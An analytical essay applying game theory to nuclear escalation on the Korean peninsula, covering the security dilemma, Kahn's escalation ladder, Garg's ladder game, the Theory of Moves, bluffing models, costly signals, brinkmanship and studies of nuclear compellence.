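Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that states are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little if a rival cheated, would gain little by cheating themselves, and expect the rival to cooperate. The security dilemma also eases when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. In Korea, the two kinds of weapon are hard to tell apart. South Korea's Kill Chain missiles are meant to destroy Northern missiles about to be launched, but they could also open a surprise attack. North Korea's artillery near the border could punish an invader or prepare the way for an invasion of the South.

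Whether such a spiral levels off depends on how strongly each side reacts. In a simplified version of a model by the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, each government wants 10 units of arms for its own reasons, plus half as many as its rival has. If one starts with 10, the other wants 15. The first then wants 17.5, the second wants 18.75, and both end up close to 20. If each wants 10 plus 80 per cent of its rival's total, they level off at 50. If each wants 10 plus its rival's full total, there is no limit. The model shows that arms can build up a long way and then stop, although nobody has won.

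Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic than Jervis. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. He also rejects the idea that the balance between attack and defence explains their behaviour. His argument applies more directly to the United States and China than to the two Koreas, but the US-Chinese rivalry also affects the peninsula. Lee (2011), in *Two Dilemmas and Vicious Cycle of Confrontation*, treats both rivalries as Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which everyone would be better off reconciling but each side's self-interest prevents it. Lee adds that allies have different interests and fears, which makes reconciliation harder to sustain. Allies can also disagree about retaliation, as they did in 1968.

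The security dilemma explains less of the build-up if one side wants more than safety. If Han is right that North Korea now intends to coerce the South, part of the build-up comes from a real conflict of aims, and reassurance alone would not stop it.

### Kahn's 44 rungs

In his 1965 book *On Escalation*, the American strategist Herman Kahn tried to list the steps by which a crisis could grow into a nuclear war. He arranged them as a ladder of 44 rungs in seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next. The table condenses the full list reproduced in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age*.

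| Rungs | Group | Examples | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | "Don't rock the boat" |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force, harassing acts of violence | "Nuclear war is unthinkable" |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums | "No nuclear use" |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war | Attacks on the superpowers' homelands |
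| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Limited strikes on military targets or property | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on the other side's forces | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Attacks on cities, "spasm or insensate war" | None |

In a passage collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn called his escalation ladder "a methodological device" for setting out a strategist's options and wrote that a small crisis need not lead to all-out war. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described it as "a ladder, not an elevator". Kahn saw escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win by doing more if the other did not match it, so he thought fear of the other side's reaction restrained governments more than the drawbacks of the step itself did.

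Real crises follow the ladder only loosely. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine followed it quite closely, but some steps came late and others not at all. Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations (rung 10) only on the day Russia invaded (rung 12). Korean crises are even less orderly. President Trump's "fire and fury" warning in 2017 sounded like a nuclear ultimatum (rung 16), but no conventional war had come before it.

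Governments can also disagree about how escalatory a step is. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* describes the 2022 proposal for a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Its American supporters presented it as a low-risk humanitarian mission. NATO leaders rejected it because it would expose their forces to enemy fire and they might be unable to control the escalation.

Even the first use of nuclear weapons has no single place on Kahn's ladder. The "no nuclear use" threshold lies between rungs 20 and 21, but rung 15 is "barely nuclear war", which Kahn imagined as accidental or unauthorised use. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, puts first use at rung 15 and counts almost thirty further ways of using the weapons.

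### A ladder that players must climb

*Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (Garg, 2026) models the ladder as a game with an exact solution. Two players take turns, and each must climb at least one rung and at most *m* rungs per turn. Whoever steps onto the rung of nuclear use loses, and the players' only aim is to avoid losing. This is the match game from the first section, except that whoever takes the last match loses.

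The outcome from a given position depends only on *r*, the number of rungs left before nuclear use. The player to move loses against a competent opponent if *r* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *m* + 1, and wins otherwise.

To prove this, suppose a player faces a remainder of 1. If only one rung is left, the player has to cross the threshold. If more are left, the player climbs some number of rungs *d*, and the opponent replies by climbing *m* + 1 − *d*. The rules always allow that reply, because *d* lies between 1 and *m*. Together they have climbed *m* + 1 rungs, so the player again faces a remainder of 1, but closer to the threshold. The opponent keeps replying this way until one rung is left.

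A player who faces any other remainder can climb just far enough to leave the opponent with a remainder of 1, which is the losing position described above. The number of rungs needed is the remainder when *r* − 1 is divided by *m* + 1, which again lies between 1 and *m*.

Garg works through a ladder of 10 rungs on which players climb one or two at a time. Here *m* + 1 is 3, and a player who must move with 10, 7, 4 or 1 rungs left loses. Play starts with all 10 rungs left, so the side that first leaves peace loses. In the example below, player A moves first, and player B answers each move so that together they climb three rungs.

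| Turn | Player | Climbs | Rung reached | Rungs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | A | 1 | 10 | 0 |

With an eleventh rung, B loses instead, because A can climb one rung at the start and leave B to move with 10 rungs to go. A thirteenth rung would make A lose again.

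In general, the side that leaves peace loses only if *m* + 1 divides the number of rungs minus one. Garg applies this result to "flexible response", the doctrine that a state should have many options between doing nothing and massive retaliation. Adding options in the middle of the ladder can help or hurt the side that moves first, depending on whether the new number of rungs meets that condition.

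However, the arithmetic is too sensitive to small changes for a government to use. Suppose players on Kahn's ladder may climb up to three rungs at a time. The side that makes the first move away from peace loses if first nuclear use comes at rung 21, because 4 divides 20, but wins if it comes at rung 15, because 4 does not divide 14. Two governments would therefore disagree about which of them was winning if they disagreed about whether an accidental explosion counts as nuclear use.

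Garg's game always ends in nuclear use, which is a deeper limitation. The theorem determines who fires first, and the other player "wins" even if the missile has just hit its capital. Garg acknowledges leaving out payoffs and presents the results as structural rather than predictive. The paper also extends the analysis to several theatres at once, but the rule that players must escalate is more important to test for Korea.

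### If either side may pass

Garg justifies this rule by the political cost of visibly backing down once a crisis has begun. That cost is real, but governments have often held back in Korean crises. The United States did not attack after North Korea shot down its reconnaissance plane in 1969. North Korean soldiers did not intervene when the tree was cut down in 1976, and in December 2010 the North did not respond to an artillery drill after threatening to retaliate.

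Garg does not solve the version in which a player may pass, but the solution is short. Suppose each player can climb or pass on every turn, and a game in which nobody ever crosses the threshold is a draw, which is better than losing and worse than winning. A player who always passes never crosses and so cannot lose. Both players can do this, so neither can force the other across. With best play, every position short of the threshold is therefore a draw, regardless of the number of rungs or the size of the steps.

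On this ladder, a player one rung below nuclear use is no more likely to be forced into it than a player at peace, so threats can accumulate almost to the top and stay there. The rules give players no reason to climb, but the security dilemma does, and so does the hope that a rival will offer concessions in return for a step back down.

Letting players climb down has the same effect. Garg notes that this makes draws possible and calls it the version most faithful to real crises, but leaves it for future work. On a single ladder with at least two rungs, correct play always leads to a draw, because a player with one rung left can step down and a player with more than one left can climb a single rung without crossing.

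A government may lose something by waiting, such as support at home, so suppose that each player can pass only a limited number of times. The player with more passes then wins from any position. If both have the same number, each pass can be answered with another, and the winner again depends on Garg's remainder. But a player with an extra pass can use it in a losing position, so that the opponent has to move from that position instead. In such a crisis, being able to wait longer would matter more than having escalated further.

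The draw also depends on waiting being safe. If a standoff carried a one per cent risk of accidental war each year, the cumulative risk over the 73 years since the armistice would be about 52 per cent. Passing keeps a player from firing first, but it does not stop an opponent who has decided to fire.

### Draws on the chessboard

Chess players may not pass, and the rule sometimes decides a game. They call a position zugzwang, German for "compulsion to move", when any move makes things worse. Suppose the two kings face each other on a file with one empty square between them. Neither may step next to the other, so the player who has to move must give way. The same holds with three or five squares between them, much as odd distances lose in Garg's game when players climb one rung at a time.

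In other positions the rule is harmless. The pawns may block each other across the whole board, so neither side can break through. The players then shuffle their pieces behind the pawns, making legal moves that work as passes, and the game is drawn. The theorem on chess in the first section allowed for such draws.

A tournament player gets half a point for a draw, and one who cannot win will play for it. The usual view of chess gives little weight to drawn games, and the 1962 article in *Proceedings* assumed that only checkmate counts. The Korean standoff resembles a blocked position much more than an attack on the king.

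A draw in chess disappoints at least one player who hoped to win. On the nuclear escalation ladder, both players would almost certainly prefer a draw to "winning", a shared preference that is impossible in a zero-sum game like chess.

A blocked chess position also doesn't become more dangerous while the players move their pieces back and forth, because a player can gain a new piece only by getting a pawn to the far end of the board, which the blocked position prevents. But North Korea has built its nuclear arsenal while its own position was blocked.

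### Looking several moves ahead

Garg's players care only about who crosses the threshold. The political scientist Steven Brams's Theory of Moves, set out in a 1994 book, considers what players want at every stage. According to Macmillan Learning's textbook chapter *Theory of Moves*, play starts in an existing situation, such as a peace or a blockade, rather than with two simultaneous choices. Either player may change its own policy, the other may respond, and they continue in turn until one declines to move. The game also ends if they return to where they started. The players need only rank the outcomes from best to worst, and they use backward induction to see where a first move would lead.

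In the mobilisation game from the first section, each country gets 3 if neither mobilises. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because country A could get 4 by mobilising alone. In Brams's theory, however, A has to look further ahead. Its move would leave B with 1, so B would mobilise too, and both would get 0. A would then stand down to get 1, and B would stop there because it would have 4. A would end up with 1 instead of 3, so it does better not to mobilise. B reasons in the same way, so neither country mobilises, even without a treaty.

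A weak point in the argument is that players in the Theory of Moves gain or lose only from the situation where they stop, not from those they pass through. B can therefore mobilise against A's army and wait for A to back down as if this carried no risk. But in the original story, war was likely once both armies had mobilised, so A might never get its turn to back down.

The textbook also considers games without the ban on cycling, since some long conflicts keep returning to old positions. Its example is the Arab-Israeli conflict. Of the 78 different games in which two players each have two strategies and a strict ranking of the outcomes, 36 allow endless cycling. A player with "moving power" can keep going until the other has to stop. This is like having more passes on the ladder, because endurance decides the result in both cases.

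### Sanctions, force and a nuclear North Korea

*Game-Theoretic Analysis of the North Korean Missile Crisis* (Jackson, 2020), an undergraduate honours project at East Carolina University, applies the Theory of Moves to the United States and North Korea. The United States can normalise relations, impose sanctions or use limited force, such as a blockade or strikes on launch sites. North Korea can go nuclear, denuclearise or choose what the political scientist Jina Kim calls "minimal compliance", which means pausing its programme and admitting inspectors while slowly continuing in secret.

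This makes nine possible situations, which Jackson ranked for each country from 9 (best) to 1 (worst). The American ranking comes first in each cell, and "or" marks a ranking Jackson was unsure about.

| | North Korea goes nuclear | Minimal compliance | North Korea denuclearises |
|---|---|---|---|
| US normalises relations | 4, 9 | 7 or 8, 7 | 9, 5 |
| US imposes sanctions | 5 or 6, 8 | 7 or 8, 6 | 3, 4 |
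| US uses limited force | 5 or 6, 2 or 3 | 2, 2 or 3 | 1, 1 |

Jackson was unsure about three things: whether the United States would prefer sanctions or force against a nuclear North Korea, whether it would prefer sanctions or normal relations with a minimally compliant one, and whether North Korea would respond to force by going nuclear or by complying. The combinations give eight games. All of them start from the situation in 2018, when the United States had sanctions in place and North Korea had paused its tests. Trump moves first by offering normal relations.

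Whether the United States prefers sanctions or force matters most to the result. In the four games where it prefers sanctions, North Korea goes nuclear and accepts them. That outcome is worth 8 to North Korea, more than anything it could get by complying. In the four games where the United States prefers force, going nuclear would be worth only 2 or 3 to North Korea, so it settles for minimal compliance. The United States then chooses normal relations or sanctions, whichever it prefers. How North Korea would respond to force does not change the result.

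Standard Nash equilibrium analysis gives a different result in the last four games. In two of them, the only equilibrium is a nuclear North Korea under American attack. The other two have no equilibrium unless the players choose at random. Jackson regards the difference as an advantage of the Theory of Moves, since players who look ahead avoid an outcome that both dislike. But they avoid it because the American threat of force is credible by assumption. In the rankings, the United States prefers force to sanctions, and North Korea knows this.

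None of the eight games ends in denuclearisation. This also follows from Jackson's rankings, in which North Korea prefers minimal compliance under sanctions (worth 6) to disarmament with normal relations (worth 5). That assumption fits North Korea's behaviour, but it presupposes an answer to the question American diplomats have been asking for three decades, which is whether North Korea would disarm in return for normal relations.

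It is also unclear how well the theory applies to a game this large. IndraStra's *Theory of Moves* (2015), an analysis of the Cuban missile crisis, praises the theory for needing only rankings of outcomes, but warns that nobody had successfully defined its equilibrium for games with more than two strategies per player. Jackson avoids this problem by using a later version, in which play stops after two consecutive passes or a fixed number of moves. The solution still includes some odd behaviour. For example, on one path through the seventh game, the United States lifts sanctions, restores them, uses force and then normalises relations, while North Korea passes every time. A real government would be unlikely to do nothing in response to an American attack.

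By December 2026 the standoff looked like the first four games, with sanctions in place and a growing Northern arsenal. This is only modest support for the model, because Jackson notes that the same combination had been typical since Kim Jong Un took power in 2011. The model is more useful for showing how a change in American preferences would alter the outcome. If the United States came to prefer normal relations with a nuclear North Korea to sanctions or force, such relations would become an equilibrium and give Kim his best outcome. Washington's failure to mention denuclearisation in August 2026 could be a small step in that direction.

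### Exercises and missile tests

The United States and South Korea hold large military exercises every year. North Korea calls them rehearsals for invasion and often tests missiles around the same time. The security dilemma is a natural explanation, since troops who practise repelling an attack also practise skills they would need to launch one.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose there are two big exercises a year, each lasting 11 days, and any launch during an exercise or within two weeks before or after it counts as a response. These periods cover 78 days a year, so about one launch in five would look like a response even if North Korea picked its dates at random. A better test would be whether launches become rarer when the alliance cancels an exercise.

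North Korea paused its missile tests after a launch in November 2017, and Jackson records none in 2018. Trump announced the suspension of large military exercises in June 2018, about seven months after the pause began. The suspension may have helped to prolong the pause, but it cannot have started it.

The tests of 2017 look more like a weapons programme than a series of replies, because they stopped once Kim had declared his nuclear force complete. Jackson's first four games describe this better than a spiral does, since in them North Korea goes nuclear because it expects sanctions, not an attack. The missile launch of October 2026 falls somewhere between a programme and a reply. The South's own hypersonic test might explain the date of the launch, but it hardly explains the missile itself, since a country needs years to develop one.

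The ladder fits the border crises better than it fits the yearly exercises. In August 2015 the two Koreas climbed several rungs in just over two weeks and then negotiated their way down, which shows that they were not bound to keep climbing. According to Lee, earlier naval battles had only limited effects on the region, but the two attacks of 2010 set off a chain of reactions involving the United States and China. How far a crisis climbs may therefore depend on the allies as well as on the two Koreas.

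The exercises and tests most closely resemble the cycles in the Theory of Moves, because after each round the troops go back to their barracks and the two sides are roughly where they were, with the same complaints. But North Korea keeps what it learned from each launch, so it has better missiles when the next round begins.

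## When does a bluff pay?

A player on the escalation ladder can always avoid using nuclear weapons first by passing. But a rival can threaten war to win a concession, and the player may give in out of fear even if the rival would never carry out the threat. Poker players face the same problem whenever an opponent makes a large bet, and a game with a single bet shows how often a bluff should succeed.

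### One bet

Two players have put a total of 100 into a pot. One of them, the bettor, looks at a hand that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong hand beats the other player's hand and a weak one loses to it. The bettor can bet another 100 or check. A check here leads straight to a showdown, in which both players show their cards and the winner takes the pot. After a bet, the other player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the 100, which also leads to a showdown.

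The bettor should bet every strong hand, since this wins at least as much as checking. It is harder to decide how often to bet a weak one. Calling wins 200 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 100 against a strong hand. If a share *b* of all bets are bluffs, the average result of calling is 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*), which is zero when *b* is one third. The opponent should always call if the share is higher than that and always fold if it is lower. So one third of bets should be bluffs, which means bluffing with half of the weak hands.

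The bettor's opponent also has to mix calls and folds. A bluff wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, while checking a weak hand gains nothing. A bluff therefore breaks even if the opponent calls half the time. If the opponent calls less often, the bettor should bluff with every weak hand.

| Bettor's policy with weak hands | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average result |
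|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Always fold | 50 |
| Bluff half the time | Calling and folding do equally well | 75 |
| Always bluff | Always call | 50 |

The 75 in the middle row is based on the opponent calling half the time. Strong hands then win 150 on average, while weak hands, including bluffs, break even. Bluffing still pays because it persuades the opponent to call some of the strong hands.

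### When a wrong call costs 10,000

Now suppose calling a strong hand costs 10,000 instead of 100, and everything else stays the same. The average result of a call becomes 200*b* − 10,000(1 − *b*), which is zero when *b* is 10,000/10,200, so the caller needs to be about 98 per cent sure that the bet is a bluff. If the bettor bluffs with every weak hand, only half of the bets are bluffs, so the opponent always folds and the bettor always wins the pot. Constant bluffing would remain safe until strong hands became rarer than about one in 51.

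A nuclear threat may therefore work even if the target government thinks it is probably empty, because a 2 per cent chance that it is real is enough. Taken literally, the model also implies that any nuclear power could get almost anything it wanted by bluffing. That has not happened, and the prediction is wrong partly because of the rules of poker.

In poker, a call forces a showdown, and the stronger hand wins automatically. But a government whose threat has been defied can still attack, wait, or decide that the defiance did not cross its line. The Korean crisis of 1994 ended without a showdown. A state's "hand" is partly a decision its leaders have yet to make, and they may not know what they would do.

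Unlike poker, a nuclear crisis is not zero-sum. A government that attacks a nuclear-armed opponent may suffer as badly as its target, so the target may reasonably put the chance that the threat is real below 2 per cent. The target can also make threats of its own. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, describe how Cold War theorists contradicted themselves by treating nuclear war as absurd when they wrote about deterrence and as a useful threat when they wrote about winning crises.

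Finally, the single bet leaves out reputation. A government that gives way may invite more demands, so calling a bluff could be worth more than the 200 in the model. But against an opponent who bluffs with every weak hand, the future demands avoided would have to be worth 9,800, or 98 more pots, for a call to break even. Reputation also affects the bluffer, because failing to carry out one threat makes the next easier to ignore.

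### Why governments hide their cards

Because war is costly, two governments that knew each other's strength and resolve could nearly always find a settlement they both preferred to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, so any split that gives both at least $31 leaves them better off than fighting.

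War becomes possible if both sides expect to win, because each then values war at $80 and no split can give $80 to both. But rational players with the same information should agree about who is likely to win. Their disagreement must come from private information, which only one side knows, such as its war plans or how much its people would endure. Fearon's main puzzle is why the two sides do not simply share this information.

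Not knowing an opponent's resolve can lead to war even when both sides agree on who is stronger. Suppose one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of $100, and the opponent's cost of war may be either $20 or $40. The first kind of opponent will accept as little as $30, and the second as little as $10. A demand for $70 is safe. A demand for $90 succeeds against the second kind but starts a war with the first, which is worth $30 to the player making the demand. The larger demand is better on average if the chance of facing the second kind is above two in three. A rational player may therefore knowingly accept almost a one in three chance of war.

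Asking the opponent about its costs reveals nothing, because whatever they are, it does best to give the answer that leads to the smallest demand. Economists call such costless statements cheap talk. In July 1914 Russian officials truthfully told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor was hiding how strongly he supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until late in the crisis.

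Governments sometimes hide strength instead of weakness. Before Japan and Russia went to war over Korea and Manchuria in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japanese spies had studied the Russian forces closely, and Japan's leaders knew how much their own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this improvement. A state that reveals its plans also risks making them useless.

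The information problem is the risk of war that arises when sides misjudge each other's strength or resolve. More talk does not solve it. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) reports that German researchers needed 257 pages to index Russian statements related to nuclear threats, and the international responses to them, up to June 2023. The number of statements is little help in judging which of them Moscow meant.

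### Signals a bluffer would not send

A signal is informative only if a less determined government would not want to send it. Theorists call this a costly signal. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly.

A government sinks costs when it pays in advance, for example by mobilising troops. If a mobilisation costs 40 and persuades the opponent to give up a disputed island, a government that values the island at 100 gains 60 by mobilising, while one that values it at 30 loses 10. An opponent who sees the mobilisation can therefore infer that it faces a government that values the island highly.

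Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down later. Suppose fighting would leave a government 20 points worse off than giving way, so it would normally give way. If its leader makes a public pledge with a 40-point penalty for breaking it, fighting becomes the better choice. The penalty doesn't apply if the opponent concedes. In Fearon's model, leaders therefore do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands makes war more likely. If the opponent has misjudged the situation and refuses to concede, neither side may have an acceptable way out.

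In equilibrium, leaders in this model never bluff with either kind of signal, whereas a good poker player bluffs with a third of all bets. Much of the difference comes from what the strong side wants. Poker players with strong hands want a call, so they gain from the opponent's doubts and have no reason to prove their strength. A determined government wants its opponent to give way without a fight, so it will give something up to distinguish itself from bluffers. Fearon admits that this reasoning fails in some real crises and does not explain why.

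Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost: instalment costs, which the government incurs over time, and reducible costs, which it can partly recover later. In experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when it was low. This is useful for governments that want to show resolve without incurring high costs or trapping themselves, though a laboratory can't reproduce the pressures of a crisis.

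### Threats that leave something to chance

Costly signals work best when a government would really prefer fighting to giving way, but almost no government would prefer nuclear war. Schelling argued that a state can credibly threaten to do something dangerous even if it can't credibly threaten to destroy itself. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. In an international crisis, a state can similarly use troop movements or limited fighting to raise the risk of an accident or an unauthorised attack, which strategists call brinkmanship.

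Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, modeled this idea. Two states let a shared risk of nuclear war rise until one backs down or disaster strikes. Powell measures a state's resolve as the greatest risk it would accept if doing so ensured that it prevailed. If *w* is the gain from prevailing, *s* the loss from submitting and *d* the loss from disaster, resolve is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

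In the nuclear version of the betting game, the caller could gain 200 or lose 10,000 by calling, and lost nothing further by folding. Its resolve is therefore 200/10,200, or just under 2 per cent. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, since a player who must be 98 per cent sure of a bluff can tolerate a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If the player would lose another 800 by folding, its resolve would rise to 1,000/10,200, or nearly 10 per cent.

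Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to accept more risk wins, but both states run the risk reached when the loser gives up. If one state would hold out until the risk reached 4 per cent and the other only until 1.5 per cent, the crisis ends at 1.5 per cent. If both had known these limits in advance, the second state would have given way at once, because holding out would have exposed it to danger for nothing. In Powell's model, crises therefore happen only when it is unclear which side has more resolve.

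A state decides how long to hold on by weighing the extra risk against the chance that its rival is about to back down. If waiting a little longer adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the player with nearly 10 per cent resolve should wait when it thinks the rival has more than about a 9 per cent chance of backing down in the meantime. The player with 2 per cent resolve needs that chance to be about 51 per cent. Since holding on never guarantees success, states usually stop well short of their limits. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

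Leaders can practice brinkmanship without being reckless, although critics have often assumed otherwise. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials thought nuclear war could begin without either side deciding to start one. They accepted some of that risk and used it to influence Soviet choices.

In the model, a missile shield that halved the damage from a nuclear strike, from 10,000 to 5,000, would almost double the caller's resolve, to 3.8 per cent. The caller would then hold out longer in a crisis. Powell concludes that an American shield would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely unless the shield was extremely effective.

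A more basic criticism is that Schelling's theory relies on events getting out of control without explaining how they would. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* criticizes some models for simply adding a player called "Nature" who may start the war. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, argues that Schelling's account of why the Cold War stayed cold fails on both logic and evidence. Zagare's alternative, perfect deterrence theory, relies on threats that a state would prefer to carry out.

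Later research has at least made the dangers more specific. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, lists faulty warning systems, misread maps and attacks on command networks, all of which have more time to cause escalation in a long war. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer. In Schram's formula, an even war lasts up to 2.8 times as long as one in which a side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the monthly risk of nuclear escalation is a twentieth of the rate at which the even war would otherwise end, the even war has a 4.8 per cent chance of turning nuclear and the lopsided war has a 1.8 per cent chance.

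Schram concludes that nuclear weapons make wars rarer, but that states may fight those that still occur more aggressively to finish them quickly. The Soviet Union's rapid crushing of the Hungarian revolution in 1956 fits this idea better than it fits the expectation that nuclear risk makes everyone cautious. But Moscow might have acted just as harshly if nuclear weapons had not existed, which weakens the case as evidence.

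### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* (2017) examines 210 attempts at compellence between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if the target refused. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and those without them 32 per cent. Nuclear challengers did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding 16 per cent of the time. The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes.

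The failures include American demands for the release of the *Pueblo* in 1968 and of the embassy hostages in Iran in 1979. A nuclear weapon is a poor tool for rescuing prisoners or taking a city intact, and the harm to the challenger from using one would far outweigh the value of most demands. Nuclear states were also hardly more likely than others to make a show of force during a crisis (78 against 74 per cent). This counts against the theory of brinkmanship because it suggests that leaders rarely use their arsenals to show they will run greater risks than an opponent.

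The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion. He found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more nuclear weapons tended to win, a result he called "strong and unambiguous" on the blog Duck of Minerva. But his data come from a general list of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 per cent of them involved no coercive threat. For example, the list counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets.

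Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates have a weakness too. They do not measure how much each state demanded, as another post on Duck of Minerva explains. Suppose strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent, and targets accept half the demands of each. The success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much. Nuclear powers might likewise use their advantage to ask for more. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear powers were less likely than other states to make demands about territory or leadership. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because two demands about territory can differ greatly in size.

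Most of these threats were not nuclear. Nobody suggested using nuclear weapons against Serbia in 1999, for instance. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, searched for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons. They found only ten and judged three of them plausible successes: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

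Both the earlier version of the study and the published one, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, explain the mixed record by whether the target expected the threat. A government that expects a nuclear threat and enters the crisis anyway is probably very determined, so the size of the challenger's arsenal will not predict who wins, and signals sent during the crisis will matter more. If the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, the target has not yet taken the nuclear balance into account, and a large advantage may force it to give way. Nuclear threats succeeded in three of ten cases, close to the 32 per cent rate for non-nuclear challengers, but with so few cases, judging one differently would change the rate by ten percentage points.

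Experiments get around the shortage of real cases, but their participants face no danger. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against the use of NATO missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. The share who thought Russia would probably use one if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 to 56 per cent, while support for ignoring the warning fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

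In the betting game, a player who saw even a 2 per cent chance of disaster would not call. Yet nearly half the survey participants wanted to defend Estonia with missiles and aircraft. They may have valued the alliance far more than the pot in the model, or been more willing to risk disaster in a survey than they would be in a real crisis.

The experiment also tested an extreme way of tying hands. Half the participants read that a Russian AI system would launch the weapon automatically, without a final decision by Putin. They put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a similar, partly automated system called Perimeter. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Two further experiments,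 one with 117 members of the British parliament, supported the effect of automation less consistently. Explicit threats also increased public support for military spending, so even a successful threat may lead the opponent to arm itself better.

### Does it help to seem mad?

If a 2 per cent chance of disaster is enough to make a target give way, a leader might convince the target that this risk exists by seeming irrational enough to carry out a ruinous threat. Strategists call this the madman theory. Ellsberg and Schelling explored the idea early in the Cold War, and President Richard Nixon later tried it. According to a Tufts University article, neither theorist ever recommended it to a president, and Nixon's attempts won no concessions.

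In *Crazy like a Fox*, Roseanne McManus ran the first large statistical test of the madman theory, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. That reputation weakened general deterrence. In crises it sometimes did harm too, but it could help under certain conditions. McManus (2019) corrected a coding error that had affected all the main results, but most of the corrections left the conclusions unchanged.

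The explanation is a commitment problem, the risk of war that arises when a side cannot bind itself to keep a promise later. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox*, a summary of McManus's research, says that seeming mad makes a leader's threats more credible but promises of peace less so. The betting game shows how this can defeat the strategy. Suppose the target sees a 10 per cent chance that a mad leader will carry out the threat if defied. It loses 820 on average by calling, so it should fold if folding is safe. But if it also sees a 9 per cent chance that the leader will attack even after getting the concession, it loses 900 on average by folding and does better to resist.

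McManus's early results suggest that seeming mad is most likely to help leaders when their goals, rather than their methods, seem extreme and the madness seems limited to one issue. This fits the commitment problem. An opponent can satisfy a leader who is fanatical about a single island by giving it up, but no similar concession would secure peace with a leader who might attack for any reason.

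## What do models of bluffing say about Korea?

Theories of brinkmanship assume that every government would rather give way than fight a nuclear war. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) instead assumed that some governments would rather fight, and that an opponent cannot tell which kind it faces. Kim Chong Woo (2020) applied two of their games to the peninsula in *Implications of Perfect Deterrence Theory for South Korea*, written for the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul. Two undergraduates and a team of American and South Korean defence analysts have also studied the standoff. The studies reach different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about what each government wants.

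### Hard and soft governments

Cold War theorists often treated nuclear rivalry as a game of Chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both sides and peace is not an equilibrium. Zagare points out in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that these theorists could explain the peace only by assuming that governments are rational when deterred and irrational when they threaten to retaliate.

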